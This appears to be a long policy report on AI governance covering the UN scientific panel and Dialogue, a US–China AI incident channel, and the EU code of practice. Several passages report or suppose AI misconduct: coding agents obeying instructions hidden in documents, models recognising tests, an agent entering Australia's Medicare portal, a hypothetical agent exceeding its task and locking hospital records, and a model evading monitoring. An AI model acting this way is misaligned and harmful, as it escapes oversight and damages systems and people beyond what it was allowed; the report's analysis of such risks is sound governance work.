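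In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a managing role at a large state-owned bank.

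### The American objection

The United States had asked for the recorded vote because it objected to the panel and the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, its representative said, "with sovereignty in mind", that they were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and said it should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

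Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Yet a month earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. It was willing to oppose other texts alone that day, because the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* lists it as the only country to vote against another text at the same meeting.

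The charge of regulation misdescribes the resolution, since neither body can regulate anything. The worry that the process may lead to regulation is more reasonable, because diplomats often turn agreed phrases into later rules, and the "common understandings" planned for 2027 would be such phrases. The panel has also not been entirely neutral about the UN's role. It starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind, and it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. A government that disputes the premise will not regard that assessment as a scientific finding.

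The appeal to core missions is less convincing. The American representative named human rights as one of those missions, and it is on the Dialogue's agenda. The resolution excludes only military AI, the part of the field closest to peace and security.

### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and launched its report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a broad consensus of the members, though no member has to endorse every point. It does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

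Its main conclusion is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Besides the ability of some models to tell when they are being tested, the panel gives several reasons why measurement is failing:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models.
- Answers to public tests can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.
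- The best models now get nearly everything right on many tests, which therefore can't tell a very capable model from a better one.

Independent parties put drugs and aircraft through standardised assessments. AI has no equivalent, so the panel concludes that assurance of its safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Governments also face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they must either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late to be useful.

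The panel considers agents a "step change" for governance. It cites research showing that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. In another study, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents would read, and the agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically help, and nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector could measure.

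Many governments feel shut out because AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI.

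Much of the report covers matters that a narrower assessment of catastrophic risk would omit. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the benefit depended on clinics that could treat patients afterwards. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, pupils did 48% better in mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, but those who relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave guided hints reduced this loss. Translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

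The panel acknowledges that it cannot say how far AI would help a private group cause a pandemic, whether productivity gains on single tasks will produce gains across an economy, or which governance measures work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to corporate codes, and found that few of those using them measure their effects in practice.

Parts of the report show signs of the short schedule. According to the summary, automated laboratories have made materials discovery ten times faster, but the body of the report makes the much weaker claim that they produce ten times as much data. The panel also contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI with almost no effect in Denmark, and treats the difference as evidence that institutions matter. The two results come from separate studies, and the American one covers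 only workers aged 22 to 25, so differences in method could explain part of the gap.

A panel that can only summarise existing research will also miss whatever developers have not noticed or not disclosed, however much time it has. For example, OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal 12 days before the launch, but apparently nobody knew, including OpenAI.

### The first Dialogue

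At the launch, Guterres was more direct than the panel's mandate allowed it to be, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! commentary by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

The co-chairs had consulted widely on the agenda and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put capacity building first, meaning helping poorer countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

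The governments' preference is understandable, since a country with few computers and no AI developers may see missing out on the technology as a more immediate problem than losing control of it. China had already urged the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". But this preference makes the Dialogue less useful to countries without AI developers for pressing the others to adopt safeguards, because a government hoping for cheap computing or investment from Washington or Beijing has a reason to stay quiet.

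The capacity to test models serves both priorities. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A scam in East Africa might also use mobile payment systems that safeguards designed elsewhere do not cover. Countries able to run their own tests could find failures that developers miss, which would improve safety and reduce their dependence.

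Governments also disagreed about human rights. The legal scholars found no mention of rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, or in the statements of Türkiye and Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. Wealth doesn't fully explain the division, because Japan is rich and Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the February vote. The scholars also found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. They consider access to technology the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

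The formal result was a summary that the co-chairs issued in September. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, credits the co-chairs with keeping all member states on board and quotes their admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

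### Evidence first, agreement later

Supporters argue that shared facts come first and solutions follow, and they do not expect a two-day meeting to produce a treaty. Guterres told the panel's first meeting that its work would help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Supporters also value equal participation, because states that helped to shape a discussion may be readier to accept the outcome. The organisers promise on the website of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that every country will have a place at the table for the first time.

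Climate policy is the main precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment in 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and states adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Biodiversity followed a similar course. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) reported in 2019 that about a million species were at risk of extinction. In 2022, governments agreed to protect 30% of the planet's land and sea by 2030.

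Neither sequence proves that the science caused the agreement, and agreement did not always bring results. Global carbon dioxide emissions, for example, have risen by more than half since 1990. Governments also play a different role in the AI panel than in the precedents, as Oweke explains.

| | IPCC (climate) | IPBES (biodiversity) | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for an assessment | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |
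| Who frames the questions | Governments help to define them | Governments help to define them | The panel, within broad subjects that the General Assembly set |
| Who approves the summary | Governments | Governments | The panel |
| Who sets the rules of procedure | A plenary of member states | A plenary of member states | The resolution does not specify |

Government approval matters to the argument about sequence. At the IPCC, delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists, and a government that has accepted a sentence there finds it awkward to dispute it in a negotiation. No government has accepted anything in the AI panel's report, so any of them can easily disregard it.

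The General Assembly chose this design partly because richer countries strongly opposed any route for political influence, although developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel. Government approval also takes time, and at the IPCC it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI assessment on a six-year cycle would be useless by the time it was published. The panel is therefore faster and more independent, but it lacks much of what made the climate reports useful to negotiators.

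AI is also harder than climate change for outsiders to study. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the temperature of the atmosphere, but the most important facts about a frontier model are in its developer's records, so researchers depend on AI companies for basic data more than climate scientists ever depended on oil companies.

### Slow, politicised and ignored

The criticism that UN bodies are slow applies to the intergovernmental side but not to the panel, which produced a substantial report within four months of its first meeting. The first agreed text on priorities is an input to the review of September 2027, 25 months after the resolution. If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow 12 to 76 times over those 25 months.

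The charge of politicisation also has some basis, although not quite in the form critics usually give it. Governments fought over the panel's membership and left its rules vague because they could not agree on them, but they did not edit the report. The British representative asked the panel to decide how it would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Oweke writes that governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates, out of the substance of the panel's work. In particular, they did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, though staff from other UN agencies take part, and the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

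The most serious criticism is that the states that matter can ignore the whole process. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. China supports the UN bodies, but it gives up little by doing so because neither body can constrain it. The United States rejects them, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave the IPCC and IPBES. The climate precedent therefore provides little reassurance, since decades of shared evidence did not stop the largest historical emitter from deciding to leave.

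A forum without powers has more to offer the other states. Most of them cannot examine a frontier model, and many have no national strategy for AI. A free assessment from scientists who do not work for a rival government gives their officials something to compare with a developer's claims. Regular meetings also let these states find out which positions they share before they negotiate with a stronger party. The assessments and meetings could help a group of middle-sized countries agree on a joint condition for access to their markets, though they would not make a developer delay a release.

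### Preparing the second session

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. The panel has begun to publish its thematic briefs, and its next annual report will be ready for the session, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

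The new co-chairs have a harder job than the first pair because a summary in their own names will no longer be enough. They need wording on priorities that governments will agree to. Agreement is easiest on capacity building, which almost every state can support. Incident notification would be a better test of the forum because it would require something of the states where the developers are based.

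The General Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies at the review in September 2027. The 40 panel members will then have almost a year and a half left in their appointments.

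## The United States–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States opposes the UN's panel and Dialogue, but it has agreed to bilateral talks with China about AI. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and promised to open a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The arrangement includes only two countries, but they are home to nearly all the frontier developers.

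American and Chinese officials had tried talks once before. They met in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, but never held a second round.

### The September agreement

Officials prepared the new agreement during trade talks on the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the Trump administration's dealings with China, met Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent also wanted a shared view of the main dangers, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

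The White House published the results of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to the new name. The Chinese text does not use that name and instead announces an "AI Dialogue". The texts also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

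Neither passage defines an incident, which matters more than the differences between the two texts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The two governments have different hopes for the talks. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and, in the same answer, asked that the UN have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

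### The November meetings

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also described a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Testing is a sensible subject for rivals because a government can share the design of a test without revealing how its own country's models scored. Some test designs are themselves sensitive, though, since a good test of hacking skill also shows a developer what to train for.

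Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules and accepts bilateral ones, but in September he was reluctant to add any guardrails.

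Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, whereas the third might cover only the order to start a campaign.

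VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. In that respect it is weaker than the earlier commitment by Biden and Xi, which both governments published. The two leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "involved" is also vague. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may have no real choice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure. He said China's armed forces want AI partly because it speeds up their decisions. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

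The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue, which officials conduct. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, counts the September session between Bessent and He as the first round and says the two sides had confirmed the next for the 27th and were preparing it within their trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. These reports give a planned date but don't confirm that the meeting took place.

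In mid-November, the promised channel was also not yet in place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements up to 17 November did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### How incident notification works

A government can warn another about an incident only if it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such systems exist. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. But the Californian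 law covers a narrow set of events, and the Chinese rule is aimed mainly at organisations whose own networks are affected.

The two governments then need to agree on a threshold for alerts. Too low a threshold would bury important alerts among trivial ones, while too high a threshold would exclude near misses that could have served as warnings. Triolo suggests notifying the other country when an agent gets into websites or other internet resources there without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not the one Chan expects.

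Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in a commentary that the two sides should first agree on grades of risk. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report, according to the commentary, which Wallstreetcn reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Agreeing on what happens after a failure to report is the hardest part, because neither government has accepted any penalty for it.

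Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff to answer calls, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. They would have to understand server logs and have the authority to contact the other side without waiting for a minister. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would bring in the two leaders quickly if an incident involved nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

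A notice that describes how an agent broke in may reveal how capable the agent is, or disclose a software flaw that the sender's own intelligence services want to use. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information. One solution is to limit what a notice must contain. To stop an intrusion, a defender needs to know when it began, which addresses to block and which files to look for, but seldom needs to know how the model works.

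The last problem is telling an accident from an attack, since both can leave the same traces. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers it unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A prompt warning is some evidence that an intrusion was an accident, because attackers rarely announce themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government discovers an intrusion and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It would expect the other side to have warned it already in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks. A warning would then raise the probability of an accident to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or 92%, and the lack of one would lower it to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. A later denial of an attack would be little evidence of an accident, because a guilty government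 would deny it too.

Once a channel exists, silence becomes suspicious, so companies that are slow to pass information to it could make a crisis worse. Warnings would also lose their value if attackers began sending them as cover for their attacks.

### Export controls as a limit on sharing

Both countries are tightening controls on AI technology while they discuss sharing information about it. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was preparing the dialogue at the same time.

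The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers may buy under licence. But Nvidia has stopped selling it to China, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

The American rules concern hardware, so they do not stop an official from describing an incident. They could still discourage Chinese companies from reporting one, because if a model escaped control while running on chips that its developer had rented in breach of the rules, a full report would reveal the breach.

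China's proposed controls bear more directly on what a notice could contain. On 16 October its commerce ministry published 40 draft additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. Of these, 14 are outright bans and 26 require a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that the core technology of a large AI model would need a licence if the model passes any one of three thresholds:

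- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese models so far have used about a fifth of that.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, or weights. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 do.
- It is among the world's top ten on a public ranking, which could be of overall performance, safety, training efficiency or even how often people use it.

The controlled technology includes unpublished weights, source code, model designs and copies saved at important stages of training. Investigators might want some of this to work out why a system misbehaved. The draft was open for comment for a month, but a duty to register such exports in advance applied immediately. The duty covers sales, licences, transfers of control to foreigners and anything else the ministry later specifies. An incident report to Washington doesn't obviously fall under the first three,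 but the last is open-ended, and a cautious company would probably ask before sharing anything. A short exemption for incident reports would remove the doubt.

### A hypothetical incident

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing a new agent on its own servers. One Monday night the agent goes beyond its task, enters the network of a hospital group in Shanghai and locks the patient records, forcing surgeons to cancel operations.

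If an AI agent running on American servers broke into a Chinese hospital's systems and caused a failure, its developer might not notice. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to record what its agent had done to Medicare's portal. The hospital would notice at once and report the failure to Chinese authorities within hours. They could then trace the intrusion to the American servers before anyone in the US government had heard of it.

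Suppose instead that the developer's monitoring catches the agent on Tuesday morning. If California's law applies at all, the company may have two weeks to report, and its report will go to a state emergency office instead of the federal officials who deal with China. If the company calls those officials anyway, they have to decide whether the event qualifies. Chan gives a closed hospital as an example of a serious incident, but the two governments' texts don't mention it, and an official who wants to spare an American company embarrassment could decide to wait.

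Next, someone has to call Beijing. Bessent could call He Lifeng, but neither is a security engineer, and by then it is late evening there. When Chinese specialists get involved, they ask for the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. The company's lawyers and American security agencies object because the record shows how the agent found a flaw that nobody else knew about. Without the record, China has only the US government's assurance that this was an accident. The two governments would have little trust in each other, since Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

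The notification could fail at every step, but some steps are much easier to fix than others. Each country can require its companies to report without asking the other, and two offices can exchange telephone numbers in an afternoon, but the two countries would have to negotiate a threshold together. A country may never be able to prove its innocence fully, and an early warning is the best substitute, so the easy steps are worth getting right.

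### How much of the risk two countries can cover

The United States and China hold so much of the world's AI computing power that a dangerous new system would probably originate in one of them. They are also the two countries most likely to turn a misunderstood accident into a military crisis. A channel between them addresses that danger directly, and adding other members would do little to improve the channel.

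A US–China channel does much less for other countries. Australia would not have learned through it about the intrusion into its Medicare portal. The channel gives the two countries no new reason to protect others from harm, which was the problem in the earlier two-builder example. It also would not reach a criminal in a third country who runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented machines. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in the discussion, but Kratsios's warning suggests that Washington would resist widening it.

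Critics can also object that the agreement doesn't restrain anyone. The September texts commit the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel, and a warning through that channel comes only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin commentary that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

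Communication can be useful even if neither side agrees to restraint. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 removed no missiles, but the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. China's draft export controls may restrain developers more than the dialogue does. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. If the final rules require a licence to publish the weights of the strongest models, fewer dangerous capabilities will spread through open releases. China would be doing this mainly to protect its technology and security, without having promised the United States anything.

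Dependence on two leaders is a more serious weakness. The military understanding rests on one minister's account of a conversation, and a tariff dispute could interrupt a dialogue that runs alongside the trade talks. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful during tensions, but the record of US–China hotlines is discouraging. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

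Technical staff who exchange minor reports every month might keep talking when ministers won't. California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested another way to proceed without the two leaders, telling Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start building trust and rules with China before Washington does. California has authority over several of the most important developers, but it can't speak for the American military or negotiate a treaty.

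Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they publish a definition of an incident there and name an office in each country, officials could run the channel without the two leaders.

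## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union is using a voluntary code of practice to try to influence what developers do before they release a model. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. It is backed by the AI Act, a binding law with fines. By contrast, the UN panel has no power over developers, and the planned US–China channel would carry a warning only after something had gone wrong.

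### The duties in the AI Act

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

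The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed this would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

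The code supplies detail that a legal duty to "assess and mitigate" risks leaves out, such as which tests an engineer should run. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance in some other way. Signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

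A company that breaks the code therefore commits an offence only if it also breaks the Act. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

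The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### Drafting the code

The Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It selected them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, among them Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel.

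More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They could comment but not vote. The chairs decided what to change, and the Commission and a board of member states then judged whether the code was adequate.

The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the legal duties began.

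### From training to release

A developer that has signed the code and is training a new model must have a safety and security framework that explains how it will judge whether the model's risks are acceptable. For each main risk, the framework sets measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each level would require. The developer must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

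The developer then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and work out how each could cause harm.

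Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and guard against a model that hides what it can do. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Outside evaluators who do not depend financially on the developer must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole, since a public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. A developer that uses this exception must treat the missing test as an added source of uncertainty.

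If the risks are unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This is the chapter's strongest commitment because it covers development and use as well as release. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

Developers must also protect unreleased models from theft. At a minimum, this includes defending against insiders and against a criminal group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt.

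By the time it releases a model, the developer must give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the developer's interpretation. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter one in the meantime. The AI Office does not license models, so a model can be on sale before any official has read the full case for its safety. The public receives only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

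After release, the developer must monitor the model and report serious incidents. The time limits run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
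| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. The five-day limit would have required it to report the breach to the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. The limit probably did not apply, because the Australian agency rated the impact as low and OpenAI was running the agent internally. Even if it did apply, the report would have gone to Brussels, and no provision of the chapter requires the developer or the AI Office to warn a victim outside the EU.

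### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission's list was slightly shorter but still included the largest signatories.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow. Others: Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
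| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said in July 2025 that the Act and the code risked slowing Europe's development of AI, and objected to anything that would expose trade secrets. xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

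Kaplan's second objection has some basis. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, whereas signatories promise to manage risks during development too. But Meta could have signed one chapter, as xAI did, so a dispute over copyright does not explain its complete refusal. Refusing to sign also did not release Meta from any duty in the Act.

None of the leading Chinese developers has signed the code. The AI Act still applies to them if the models they offer in Europe pose systemic risk, even if those models are open-weight. However, withdrawing a model from the market does little once people have downloaded it, and a fine is harder to collect from a company with few assets in the EU.

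### The complaint about privileged access

The companies that would have to follow the code also helped shape it. Besides the surveys and working groups, the chairs held separate workshops for model providers. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, which had weakened the text.

Changes between drafts are more informative about influence than separate meetings, which are evidence only of access. The clearest change concerns fundamental rights. The second draft required every developer of a frontier model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved that risk to an optional list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, protested that the text was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

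The chairs argued that other laws dealt better with these risks, including the EU's data protection law and the parts of the AI Act on finished products. The Center for Democracy and Technology replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing law does not cover the risks to rights that come from the underlying models. The EU has since weakened the chairs' argument by postponing the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027.

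The final text partly reverses the position of the third draft. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but discrimination has not returned to the compulsory list. A risk to rights counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Many cases of discrimination would fail that test, since much weaker models can also be biased.

The second change concerns workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against them. In the final text, this is only one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture".

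The changes alone do not prove that the companies caused them. The chairs had no financial interests in the outcome, and they cited difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in their statement. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains one such constraint: the code may help providers meet existing duties but cannot create new ones. Article 55 has no provision on retaliation, so a commitment on it was open to legal challenge. The developers also did not get everything they might have wanted, since outside testing and the promise to hold back an unacceptable model both stayed in the code.

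The main developers' greatest influence probably came from their ability to refuse to sign the code, rather than from the workshops. A voluntary code fails without their signatures, and the chairs knew this while they were writing. Giving every participant equal time with the chairs would not have changed that. The Act partly addresses the problem by allowing the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code is ready in time.

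### Staff who raise concerns

Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture and take steps to ensure that the people responsible for risk take a balanced view of it. Examples of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy. Another example is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace.

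Signatories make a firmer promise to outside evaluators than to employees. They "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Normally the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An employee who finds a flaw in the model can rely only on an example of good practice in the code and whatever protection the law gives her.

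An engineer who discovers that a model can evade its monitoring could tell the AI Office, but the code doesn't require her to do so or let her refuse to work on the release. The chairs considered existing legal protection too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

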